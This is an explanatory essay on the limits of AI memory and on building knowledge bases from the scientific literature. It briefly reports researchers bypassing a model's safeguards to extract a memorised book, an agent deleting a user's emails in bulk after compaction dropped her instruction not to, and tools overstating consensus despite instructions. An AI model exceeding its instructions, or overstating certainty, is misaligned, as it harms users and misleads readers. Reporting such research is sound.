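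Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed this clue in *NoLiMa*. In one example, the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to connect the opera house with Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly in short texts and 69.7% in texts of 32,000 tokens. Most of the other models lost more than half their short-text score.

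Longer text can also make a model reason worse, even when the model finds everything it needs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du, Tian and colleagues added filler to maths, programming and question-answering tasks. Even when models could repeat the relevant passages perfectly, their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the text grew. It also fell when the filler was blank space, and when the researchers blocked attention to the filler, a result that distraction can't explain. Asking the model to recite the relevant passages before solving the problem helped, because it turned a long task into a short one.

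Newer models do much better, but they still find facts more reliably than they reason over a whole text. GraphWalks, a test from OpenAI, fills the context window with a list of links between labelled points. In one type of question, the model must find every point that links directly to a given point. It has to check the whole list, but finding one point doesn't depend on finding another. In the other type, it must find the points a certain number of steps away, so it can't look for the points at the second step until it has found those at the first.

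Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, scored 97.5 out of 100 on the first type with texts of up to a million tokens, according to Agentpedia, a site that covers AI models. On the second type, its score fell from 91.1 with texts of up to 256,000 tokens to 79.4 with texts of up to a million. The earlier Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Small errors add up when each step depends on the last. A model that makes each search correctly 97.5% of the time will get nine in a row right only about 80% of the time.

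Smaller open models have improved too. In one test, the model must reproduce its answer to a specified one of eight similar requests hidden in a conversation of 128,000 tokens. The largest Gemma 4 model scored 66.4% and its predecessor 13.5%.

These results suggest that a model with 125 papers in its context window will be better at finding every paper that used a certain reagent than at finding every contradiction between papers. Finding contradictions involves 7,750 pairs of papers, and a contradiction may depend on details from several pages of each. An agent can make this easier by comparing a few papers at a time and writing down what it finds, but it then relies on its notes as well as its context window.

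### What the weights can store

A model's capacity to memorise is hard to measure, because a model that gives the right answer to a sum may have memorised the answer or learned to add. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues avoided this problem in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025) by training models on random strings of bits. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the capacity only from about 3.5 bits per weight to 3.8, so most of the extra bits were not used for memorisation.

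The models in these experiments had at most about 1.5 billion weights. If the same rate holds, a model with 70 billion weights can store about 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes, which is about 250 times the estimate Bostrom cites for an adult brain. A good compression program could fit a 77,000-word novel into roughly 55 kilobytes, so the model would have room for more than half a million novels. But large models in 2024 were typically trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text, equivalent to about 150 million novels, so the model could store at most a small fraction of its training text.

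In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) looked for texts that models have memorized. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of doing this for 42% of the first Harry Potter book. A 50% chance requires an average probability of 98.6% for each of the 50 correct tokens. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel from 2009, the model had at least a 50% chance for only 0.13% of the book.

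Commercial models have memorised books as well. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word after the researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% without a bypass. GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4% because it soon refused to continue, so its result reflects its safeguards more than its memory.

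Popular books appear in training data many times, in full and in quotations. Scientific papers also vary widely in how often they appear. A model may be able to recite the opening of Watson and Crick's paper on DNA but only vaguely recall a rarely cited paper on fungal enzymes. Specialised research depends heavily on rarely cited papers.

### Why models get rare facts wrong

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured how repetition in training data affects factual recall. For each question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer. One model with 176 billion weights answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Later models know more, but they are still less likely to recall a fact that appears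 only once in their training data.

Rare facts are also hard because other facts don't help to predict them. A model that has forgotten the boiling point of an alcohol can estimate it from similar alcohols, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove a minimum error rate for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training, unless it declines to answer.

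Later training could teach the model to decline to answer, but most tests discourage this. A test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know" rewards guessing, since even a random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% sure. A model trained to do well on tests without that penalty will tend to give a plausible birthday or melting point as confidently as a correct one.

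### Learning after training

People can remember an event after experiencing it once. Park (2026), in *Position*, attributes this to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that stores each event using a small set of neurons. Similar events therefore stay separate, and a single cue can bring back a whole event. The word "summer" might bring back memories of sand, the sound of waves and the smell of the breeze. Habits instead form through many small corrections after success or failure.

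Park argues that language models, whose weights change a little at a time, learn only in the second way. Park concludes that models need an equivalent of the hippocampus before they can match people at long-term planning, symbolic reasoning and awareness of their own thinking.

The comparison fits the weights better than the whole system. A context window can hold a new fact after one exposure, and attention can retrieve it from a partial cue, but the fact is lost when the session ends. Park's claim about symbolic reasoning has also held up poorly. Genewein and colleagues list a computer-checked AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about the limits of quantum computers, among the results of 2026.

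A model learns little from simply training on a new text. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues asked a model with seven billion weights questions about short passages it could no longer see. It answered 32.7% correctly before training on the passages and 33.5% afterwards. They then had the model write out what each passage implied, and rewarded it for the versions it learned the most from. Training on these raised accuracy to 47.0%. A model seems to become able to use a fact when it has trained on it in several forms. But when the researchers trained the model on one passage after another, it began to forget the earlier ones.

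Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues reduced this forgetting in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). Their model included a large set of memory slots, and each token used only a few of them. To teach the model a new fact, they changed only the slots that the fact used much more than ordinary text did. The table shows how far the model's score on questions about older knowledge fell after it learned new facts.

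| Method | Fall in score on older knowledge |
|---|---|
| Changing all the weights | 89% |
| Low-rank adaptation | 71% |
| Changing selected memory slots | 11% |

This resembles the way Park says the hippocampus keeps events separate. The experiment was small, and the leading companies still sell models whose weights stay fixed between releases. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, came out on 17 November 2026 with knowledge up to 18 May, so it was already six months behind the literature.

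### Notes and newer kinds of memory

An agent that works for days will produce more text than its context window can hold. The usual solution is compaction, in which the system deletes or summarises older material. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives an example of this going wrong (*I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, 2026). A woman asked an AI agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any. Compaction removed the second instruction, and the agent began deleting her emails in bulk.

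Files are safer, because an agent can go back to the original wording. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saves finished code to the user's computer, so it no longer needs to keep the details in its window. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens and improves its work by using its own notes. Agents can also search for stored passages that resemble the current task. Ten passages of 500 tokens each take up half a percent of a million-token window.

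Several experimental memory systems are meant to preserve more than a summary does. Yamanaka and colleagues describe GAM, which stores past input as uncompressed pages and extracts what it needs when a question arrives. EM-LLM divides long texts into episodes wherever the next words are surprising, then retrieves the relevant episodes. A change of topic in a laboratory log would probably start a new episode.

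Titans, from Google, changes some of its weights as it reads. It contains a small network that learns to return the right value when given a key, as a key-value cache does. A large error means the input was surprising, so the network changes more to store it. Older content gradually fades to make room. Unlike a cache, this memory doesn't grow with the text, but its recall is inexact for the same reason that recall from weights is.

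*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compress a large collection of documents into a small cache that a model can load in place of the full text. The system generates conversations about the documents and trains the cache on them. This performed about as well as having the documents in the context window and used 38.6 times less memory. At that ratio, the 328-gigabyte cache would shrink to 8.5 gigabytes. The training takes time, so the method is better suited to a reference work that thousands of instances will consult than to this morning's results.

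### Knowledge that an agent can't write down

Lee thinks that notes leave out the most important part of what a researcher knows. To illustrate, Lee gave ChatGPT nine paragraphs of an unpublished 2012 essay. It correctly named Lee as the author, though it could not give a specific reason. The model had learned to recognise Lee's style in training, but it had no explicit rule it could pass on.

People acquire this kind of knowledge constantly, but a model acquires most of it before its weights are fixed. Lee compares today's agents to an office that hires a different temporary worker every week. Each worker is well trained and leaves excellent notes, but hunches and half-formed theories are lost because nobody can write them down. As an intern at Google in 2010, Lee spent weeks reading before writing the few lines of code needed to add one column to a database. Lee accepts that an AI agent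 could do that reading in seconds and go through hundreds of such handovers in the time a person takes to complete one. But Lee believes that original insights grow out of hunches, and concludes that people will have to do the deep thinking "for at least the next few years".

Lee observed in the first half of 2026 that context windows had been stuck at around a million tokens for a couple of years. The newest models still have windows of about that size.

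The conclusion has held up less well. Genewein and colleagues describe how AI converted Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. At ten tokens a line, the program is five times as long as a million-token window. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem worked on an even longer proof, using a shared map of it. These projects show that written records can support very long work, although both projects suit the method unusually well. Each new instance can use a compiler or a proof checker to find out whether a piece is correct, so it doesn't need its predecessor's hunches.

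Other mathematical results, such as OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, required original ideas. Lee assumes that the raw material for an insight has to build up in one mind during long work. But a model may already have the useful hunches from training, or may develop them within one session, before any handover. Training is a plausible source because mathematics depends on a literature that models have read.

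Lee's argument is stronger for a laboratory with a new instrument. After two years, a technician can tell from the shape of a signal that a sample is contaminated, long before they can explain why. No training data contains that knowledge, and an agent's notes might not either. The successes in mathematics and programming don't test this case.

Latent communication could pass on some of this unwritten knowledge if an agent's successor received its key-value cache instead of a summary. Later training on records of the agents' work might also pass it on, but months late, and only if the records included both the signal and what the sample turned out to contain.

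### Larger working memories and harder problems

Bostrom suggests that a larger working memory helps a mind grasp complex relationships. If so, people should struggle when too many factors interact, and there is some evidence that they do. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which several factors affected one another. Performance declined from three factors to four, and with five it was no better than chance. The participants had experience with statistics, so unfamiliarity with graphs doesn't explain the decline.

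Many research problems involve more than four factors. Thirty genes that may influence a disease form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. A biologist can have a computer test every combination, but can't see at a glance how the combinations fit together. A mind that could see this might notice which ones were worth testing.

The GraphWalks scores suggest that having the data in a context window does not give a model this ability. Sotala (2017) argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that adding memory chips to a computer simulating a human brain would likewise not enlarge the simulated person's working memory. People's working memory may differ because some separate relevant from irrelevant information better than others, which depends more on how the brain is organised than on how much it can store.

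Sotala's explanation of expertise also gives a modest role to quantity. Experts have learned mental representations that they use to understand what a situation means, what to expect and which details matter. Novices try to reason through all the options and often do badly because they don't know what to consider. Sotala cites a case from the psychologist Gary Klein in which a firefighter ordered his crew out of a house just before the floor collapsed. The fire was hotter and quieter than an ordinary kitchen fire, and water had less effect on it. The firefighter did not know that it was burning in the basement below them, and at first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception.

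Three observations were enough because he had seen many kitchen fires. In Sotala's account, an expert learns the smallest set of cues that leads to the right action, and data beyond what the decision requires doesn't help. An AI system might still find useful cues that people have missed.

Experts also need feedback to learn the right cues. Sotala cites a comparison of professions in which weather forecasters and chess masters performed well, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists did badly. Forecasters repeat the same task and quickly find out whether they were right. A model that memorised a century of market commentary would not learn to pick shares from it if it contained no reliable signals.

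Sotala agrees with Bostrom, though, that a larger working memory could help with mental simulation, in which a person imagines how a situation will develop. People usually manage about three causal factors and six steps. One professor forecast Poland's change to a market economy fairly accurately from inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, but did not foresee that the government would be cautious about closing unproductive factories. Adding that fourth factor could have improved the simulation considerably, and AI systems might handle far more factors.

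Evidence from the most successful amateur forecasters in a large American project is mixed. They predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants did 100 days ahead. Sotala thinks they considered more possibilities than most people do, but probably not vastly more. A few well-chosen factors seem to have helped more than a long list would have. Sotala sees this as a reason for optimism about AI, because moderately larger simulations might bring a large gain.

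### Narrow channels, abstraction and forgetting

Neil Lawrence compares minds by their embodiment factor, the rate at which a mind processes information divided by the rate at which it can take in or send it. This factor is much higher for people than for machines. Lawrence argues that people form abstractions because they can communicate so little.

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations per second are probably enough to match what a brain does. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, so a person performs roughly 26 trillion operations for each bit spoken. A modern AI chip performs about as many operations per second, but its link can carry 400 billion bits per second, or one bit for every 2,500 operations. The human ratio is about ten billion times higher. If the brain estimate were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the human ratio would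 still be at least about ten million times higher.

Models learn many abstractions from human text despite their bandwidth, but the abstraction barrier that Genewein and colleagues describe may remain. A model could use the concept of a gene very well without being able to invent it from breeding records, as Gregor Mendel's successors did.

Language models have a bottleneck too, in how much they can store. A model with 70 billion weights that reads 15 trillion tokens can store only about one bit for every 60 tokens, so it must find patterns that help to predict many texts at once, such as grammar or the rules of arithmetic. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual examples until their capacity was full. With more data, they memorised less of each example and became better at predicting text they had never seen. So limited storage can push a machine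 towards general patterns even if it communicates quickly.

Blake Richards and Paul Frankland make a related argument about animals in *The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (2017). They hold that memory exists to guide good decisions. Forgetting helps, they argue, because it removes outdated facts and because losing details prevents overfitting, the mistake of treating accidents as part of a pattern. Suppose a chemist runs a reaction ten times and gets slightly different yields. A curve through all ten results will predict the eleventh worse than a simple line will, because the curve also reproduces the measurement errors.

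Some details are worth keeping, however. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman proved that when data contain many rare categories, a learner often has to memorise single examples to reach the best possible accuracy. For example, a doctor who has seen only one patient with a rare disease has no other cases to generalise from, so forgetting that patient means losing what the case taught about the disease. An AI system can keep such a case word for word in a file while its weights hold the general pattern, but the file helps only if something in the next patient's record prompts the system to search for it.

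## Can the scientific literature be turned into a knowledge base that is ready to use?

A predigested knowledge base would group the findings of thousands of papers by the questions they help to answer, so much of an agent's searching would already be done. Working out what the papers establish together is much harder than having a model read them. The 3.53 million articles published in 2024 come to about 28 billion tokens, which a leading model could read for only about $226,000 at $8 per million tokens.

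### Five steps from papers to usable claims

Turning the scientific literature into a knowledge base means extracting the claims in each paper, linking each claim to its evidence and conditions, reconciling claims that conflict, grading the reliability of each claim, and updating the knowledge base as new papers appear.

Paper A reports that a catalyst converts 62% of the starting material, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 3 percentage points. Paper B reports 74% for the same catalyst, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. To these extracted claims, the linking step adds the reaction temperatures, 60°C in A and 80°C in B, and where the numbers appear in each paper.

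To reconcile the claims, the system first checks whether chance could explain the gap. The standard error of the difference is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, so a gap of 12 points is 2.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. The entry should give both figures with their temperatures and add that temperature may explain the difference. Its grade should be low for now, because only one laboratory has tested each temperature. A crude system might instead average the results, weighted by precision, and report 66%, which would be misleading at both temperatures.

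Then paper C reports 61% at 80°C, with a standard error of 3. Temperature now looks like a poor explanation, so the system has to look for something else that sets B apart, such as a purer solvent. It can do this only if the linking step recorded the solvent, even though the solvent seemed irrelevant at the time.

Some disagreements are about what a term means. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested AI tools on papers about the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe thunderstorms to western Europe. The original 1968 definition describes the plume as a layer of warm, dry air above moist air, but several later papers describe it as warm and moist. No measurement can settle whether the plume is dry or moist, because the papers describe different layers of air.

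Even finding the conflicts is difficult. Checking every pair of articles from 2024 would take about six trillion comparisons, so a system has to sort claims by topic first, and it may then miss conflicts between papers that use different terms. Meta-analysis, a standard statistical method for combining results, works best when studies use the same methods. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* points out that when methods differ, there may be no common scale for comparing the results. The usual alternative is a written review, which other researchers may find hard to reproduce.

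A knowledge base is more useful if it shows where findings are disputed. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (Zhang, 2026) describes a set of research skills for Claude Code that sorts a literature into established findings, contested findings, null findings, mechanisms, methods and gaps. Null findings, where researchers looked for an effect and didn't detect one, would otherwise be easy to leave out of a summary.

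### Forms a knowledge base can take

The forms below differ in how many of the five steps someone has completed before the user asks a question.

| Form | What it saves the user | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge absorbed in training | Searching | Poor recall of rare facts, no reliable record of sources, nothing recent |
| Retrieval over papers | Finding relevant passages | Missed papers, and the same reconciling to do for every question |
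| Knowledge graph | Reading, when a question concerns how things are related | Lost conditions and uncertainty |
| Encyclopedia written by a model | Reading and reconciling | Errors and false agreement in fluent prose, and pages that go out of date |
| Formal library | Checking | Limited to what people or AI systems can state and prove formally |

A knowledge graph stores findings as links between named things, such as a drug and the enzyme it blocks. *SMARTEN* mentions graphs extracted from biomedical papers, including one that connects food, medicine and mental illness. A program can follow these links across many papers. But if one link connects a drug to lower inflammation and another connects lower inflammation to better memory, the program may infer that the drug improves memory, even when the first result came from mice and the second from people over 70.

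Retrieval leaves the papers as they are and searches them when someone asks a question. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches 45 million open-access papers, split into 234 million passages of 250 words. A small model turns each passage into a row of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar rows. For each question, the system takes the 100 passages whose rows are closest to the question's and adds results from keyword and web searches. A second model ranks the passages by reading each one alongside the question. A language model then drafts an answer from the top-ranked passages, comments on its own draft, searches again if something is missing, and checks the citations.

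The store averages about five passages, or 1,300 words, per paper, so it must leave out much of the text of many papers. The model also has to reconcile the passages again each time someone asks a similar question. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* warns that a model may attribute a finding to the wrong paper, or produce a summary that reflects its training data more than the papers it retrieved.

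An encyclopedia avoids the repeated work. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised a version called the LLM wiki, in which a model turns a folder of documents into linked pages. When someone adds a document, the model updates the relevant pages, flags contradictions and logs the change, according to R&D World's *Is Karpathy's viral LLM wiki helpful?* A forum essay, *The case for an online encyclopedia managed by AI agents*, proposes a similar encyclopedia for all subjects, which would be updated whenever a major journal publishes an article.

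Frequent updates can turn a page into a pile of additions. *Streaming Knowledge Compilation* (2026) describes a compromise in which the system immediately adds new facts to the relevant sections and periodically rewrites the whole wiki from its accumulated sources.

The best-known formal library is Mathlib, a collection of more than 200,000 theorems written in Lean. A computer has checked every proof, so a user can build on a theorem without checking its proof again.

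### Whether compiling in advance pays off

Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, compared a wiki against single-round vector retrieval on 13 questions about 24 papers. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the wiki and answered the questions with both systems. Two AI judges scored the wiki's answers much higher for connecting findings from different papers. But the wiki used about 21 times as many tokens per question as retrieval, because an agent had to browse its pages. Cochran had expected it to need more tokens to build but fewer to answer each question.

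Splitting each question into parts and searching for each part separately removed about 94% of the wiki's advantage over retrieval on questions that required combining papers, though there were only four such questions. Two people also checked whether the cited sources supported the claims. The sources supported 78% of the claims for retrieval, and either 78% or 86% for the wiki, depending on the checker.

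Cochran describes a larger experiment by Huerta (2026) that loaded a whole wiki into the model's context from a cache. The wiki scored 4.38 out of 5 and retrieval scored 4.08, but the wiki fell behind retrieval as it grew. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) also reports better answers from compiled pages than from retrieved passages, especially for questions that take several steps. According to the paper, an agent may get worse at choosing pages once a wiki has tens of thousands of them. These experiments don't show that a knowledge base covering all of science would work, because it would need far more pages.

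### How accurate are AI syntheses?

In 2023 the research organisation FutureHouse built one of the first large encyclopedias written by a model. *WikiCrow* (Rodriques, 2023) describes how the system drafted articles on the 15,616 human genes that had no proper Wikipedia article. With 50 instances working in parallel, each taking about eight minutes per article, it finished in a few days. Rodriques estimates that an expert would have needed 60,000 hours, or 30 years of full-time work. Judging by a sample of 100, about 9% of the statements were wrong, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 16%.

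*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) compared a later version of WikiCrow with Wikipedia. Experts who didn't know which text they were reading found that the cited source failed to support 13.5% of WikiCrow's statements and 24.9% of Wikipedia's. Volunteers write Wikipedia, so this was an easier standard than a review by specialists.

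Skarlinski and colleagues also used the underlying system, PaperQA2, to look for contradictions. It found an average of 2.34 per paper in 93 biology papers, and experts agreed with 70% of them. In one case, a paper said a gene variant had a positive effect on brain structure in people with schizophrenia, while a later paper found that the variant's effects on the brain increased the risk of schizophrenia. The first claim is about people who already have the illness and the second is about the risk of developing it, so someone would still have to decide whether they conflict.

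Sixteen scientists compared OpenScholar's answers with 108 answers by doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who had spent about an hour on each. They preferred OpenScholar's answer 51% of the time when it used a small model and 70% when it used GPT-4o, but they preferred GPT-4o without retrieval only 32% of the time. Length may explain some of this. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026), the two versions of OpenScholar wrote 706 and 1,447 words on average, and the human experts wrote 424. The scientists preferred OpenScholar mainly for its breadth and depth of information, which doesn't show that its answers were correct more often. Nature Asia's *Improving AI-guided reviews of scientific literature* (2026) reports that the developers don't think such systems can fully automate literature reviews.

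In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe Edison Scientific's system of the same name, whose agents search the literature and analyse a dataset in parallel in runs of up to 12 hours. The agents save their results in a shared memory store, which the system uses to choose the next tasks. An average run covers 1,500 papers, more than six years' reading for the average respondent in the Tennessee survey. *Automating the practice of science* suggests that people may manage only a few hundred articles in a review.

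Scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on the literature, but only 57.9% (11 of 19) for those that interpreted the two together. The last figure is imprecise because the sample is so small, but it suggests that the system is weakest at interpreting data and literature together, which is the work a digested literature is supposed to save its users.

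Al Kalbani and colleagues tested newer systems on the whole process of writing a review. Human researchers had already found and classified 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume. They gave all of these articles to OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM, and asked each to build a database with a supporting quotation for every article. All of Codex's and Claude Code's quotations were word for word, while NotebookLM altered seven of its 101.

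The tools were worse at judging how deeply an article covered the plume. They recognised all 18 articles that discussed it in depth, but they also classified between 40% and 79% of the 84 passing mentions as in-depth. A knowledge base with this fault would make a topic look much better studied than it is.

Two meteorologists then scored written syntheses without knowing which tool had produced them. On a five-point scale, average scores ranged from 3.6 to 4.3 for accuracy and from 2.3 to 4.2 for insight. Both reviewers scored every tool lower for insight than for accuracy. The tools also overstated how much researchers agreed, despite instructions not to, and one claimed "absolute consensus". The instructions penalised unsupported statements and never asked for interpretation, which may have made the syntheses duller. The test covered one topic, with one run per tool, so results could differ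 with other topics or instructions.

Such errors are hard to catch. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes an automatically written review that seemed competent at first but discussed its sources in vague terms, which only someone who knew the field would notice. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with doctoral-level training to check AI-written reports on their own subjects. Even these specialists correctly judged only 60.8% of the claims with known answers that the researchers had hidden among the rest.

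The specialists did much better as referees. In a second procedure, an AI system that disagreed with a recorded verdict had to submit evidence, and a specialist decided whether its case was stronger than the existing one. After four rounds, the specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9%. A knowledge base could work the same way, giving each claim a verdict and supporting reasons, which anyone could challenge.

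### Wrong, unpublished and inaccessible results

A perfect summary of the literature would still contain the literature's mistakes. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. Although 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, only 36% of the repeats did. A similar project in cancer biology, published in 2021, found that positive effects were typically 85% smaller when other researchers repeated the experiments.

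Grading is meant to deal with this. A system can give more weight to large studies and to results that independent laboratories have confirmed. If it records which results each claim depends on, it can also flag the affected claims when a result fails. Journals have no comparable mechanism, so researchers often go on citing discredited papers. However, nobody has tried to repeat most findings, so the system would often have little evidence to grade them on.

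Missing results are a bigger obstacle, because careful reading can't recover them. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared published antidepressant trials with the records of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator. The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. Of the other 36, 22 were not published and 11 were published as if the drug had worked. Anyone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive.

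Trial registries now make it easier to notice missing results, but most laboratory research has no registry. Publishing every failed attempt, as Liu and colleagues propose, would help with future work. AI agents can log their failures automatically, so a company's private record of its experiments could be more complete than the public literature.

Paywalls are a more practical problem. When Al Kalbani and colleagues had five tools search for the 102 articles, the best found 42 and all five together found 57. With a university library login, Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. Some publishers' websites also blocked automated requests for articles that were free to read, and one journal's older articles were available only as scanned images, which the tools couldn't search.

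These gaps can distort a knowledge base as well as shrink it. Without the login, Codex found 59% of the articles published since 2020 but only 28% of those from before 2000. A system might therefore describe an idea as new when researchers had already tested and rejected it in the 1980s. Agreements with publishers could fill many of these gaps. Copyright generally protects an author's wording but not the facts, so extracted claims may be easier to share than the papers, although licences can still restrict automated copying.

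### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge would be missing even from a complete and accurate literature. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a face, for example, without being able to explain how.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser after Canadian researchers had published the design. No laboratory succeeded by using written instructions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had a working laser. Collins later explained that one of the wires had to be short. Scientists who copied a working laser kept the wire short without realising that it mattered, so they could pass on knowledge they did not know they had.

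Papers leave out many ordinary details too. The cancer biology project planned to repeat 193 experiments, and none of the original papers described its experiment in enough detail to repeat it without asking the authors. Zhang argues that every stage of social research, from choosing a question to interpreting the results, depends partly on tacit knowledge. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, lists tacit experimental understanding among the areas where people are still better than AI.

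Some of this knowledge could be recorded. A camera would have captured the length of the laser's wire, even if nobody had thought to mention it. Robotic laboratories could also help, because a robot needs explicit instructions for every movement. If it completes an experiment, its instructions and settings contain all the information the robot needed, though they may omit something about the room or the materials that makes the experiment fail elsewhere.

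### Errors that spread and details that disappear

Users of a shared knowledge base also share its mistakes. If each entry has a 9% chance of being wrong, as in the first version of WikiCrow, and an agent's argument relies on five independent entries, the chance that all five are right is only 62%. If the entries were only as accurate as Kosmos's statements about the literature, the chance would be 37%.

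An error can also appear to gain support as it spreads. If an agent repeats a false entry in a paper, the knowledge base might then count that paper as a second source. Human researchers have made the same mistake. In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced how a claim about the cause of a muscle disease became accepted. Of the ten papers with original data on the claim, the four that supported it received 94% of the citations, and the six that weakened or contradicted it received 6%. Later authors then cited one another, which made the claim seem far better supported than it was.

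One of the syntheses of the Spanish plume literature inherited an error of this kind when it described the plume as moist, as several papers do. A system can reduce the risk by counting experiments instead of papers and by tracing each claim back to the original data. A shared base also has an advantage over journals, because one correction reaches every user at once. But agents may already have used the false entry in other work, so the system would need a record of which ones did.

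As with agents' logs, a summary can also leave out a detail that a later question needs, like the solvent in the catalyst example. Cochran reports that Huerta's wiki lost substantial quality when a model compiled it in a single pass, and that repeated revisions restored the quality. *Writing literature reviews with AI* warns that reading even a good review is no substitute for reading the papers.

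Yamanaka and colleagues' remedy of keeping the originals would work here too. The full text of 45 million papers, at 8,000 tokens each, would take up only about 1.4 terabytes. An agent could start from a summary and open the originals when it needed more detail. But it would have to notice that something was missing, and a well-written summary gives little sign of what it leaves out. For an unusual question, searching the papers directly may work better, though this loses much of the time that digestion was supposed to save.

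### Why mathematics and code are easier

Most of these difficulties are much smaller in mathematics. A theorem has to state all its assumptions, and if one that the proof needs is missing, Lean rejects the proof. By contrast, a chemist can forget to mention the solvent and still publish. As King notes, mathematicians establish claims by proof, not physical experiment, so their results don't vary between laboratories. Small doubts also don't add up over a long argument, because the computer checks every step. This is why dozens of agents could safely build on one another's results when they formalised Fermat's Last Theorem.

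Formal mathematics is also easier to update than biology. If someone changes a definition in Mathlib, the computer finds every proof that no longer works. When a biologist withdraws a result, nobody receives a list of the experiments and treatments that depended on it.

Readers can still misunderstand the theorems in a formal library, because the computer checks that each proof establishes its statement but not that readers interpret the statement correctly. In Mathlib, for example, dividing any number by zero gives zero. This convention makes the library simpler to use and causes no contradiction, but a reader who doesn't know it could misunderstand a theorem involving division. Mathlib also contains little about which approaches failed or why a theorem is interesting, so it replaces only part of what a mathematician learns from papers and colleagues.

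Software falls somewhere in between. Programmers have shared code libraries for decades, and most people who use a sorting function never read its code. An agent can run a program and see within seconds whether it passes its tests. But the tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, so a widely used library can contain a serious fault for years.

Parts of laboratory science have some of the same advantages. Biologists store protein and gene sequences in standard formats, and King credits these collections with helping to make AlphaFold possible. AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and its database now has predicted structures for more than 200 million of them. A sequence means much the same thing in every laboratory, so a model can learn from millions of sequences without reading the papers they came from. But a finding that a drug slowed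 the growth of a cell culture depends on the cells, the dose, the timing and how the researchers measured growth, and a knowledge base needs all these details before anyone can safely use the result.

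## Does access to so much knowledge lead to discoveries?

Two facts in different parts of the literature can together imply a third that nobody has noticed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson called such overlooked implications "undiscovered public knowledge". A system that has read the literature of every field ought to be good at finding them.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In Raynaud's syndrome, small blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten too much in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on software that looks for links between separate findings, describes how Swanson linked the syndrome to fish oil. A few articles on Raynaud's reported that patients have unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. Other articles, which never mentioned Raynaud's, showed that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery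 workflow* adds that patients' platelets tend to clump together and that fish oil reduces clumping. These findings suggested that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's, but nobody had connected them before Swanson.

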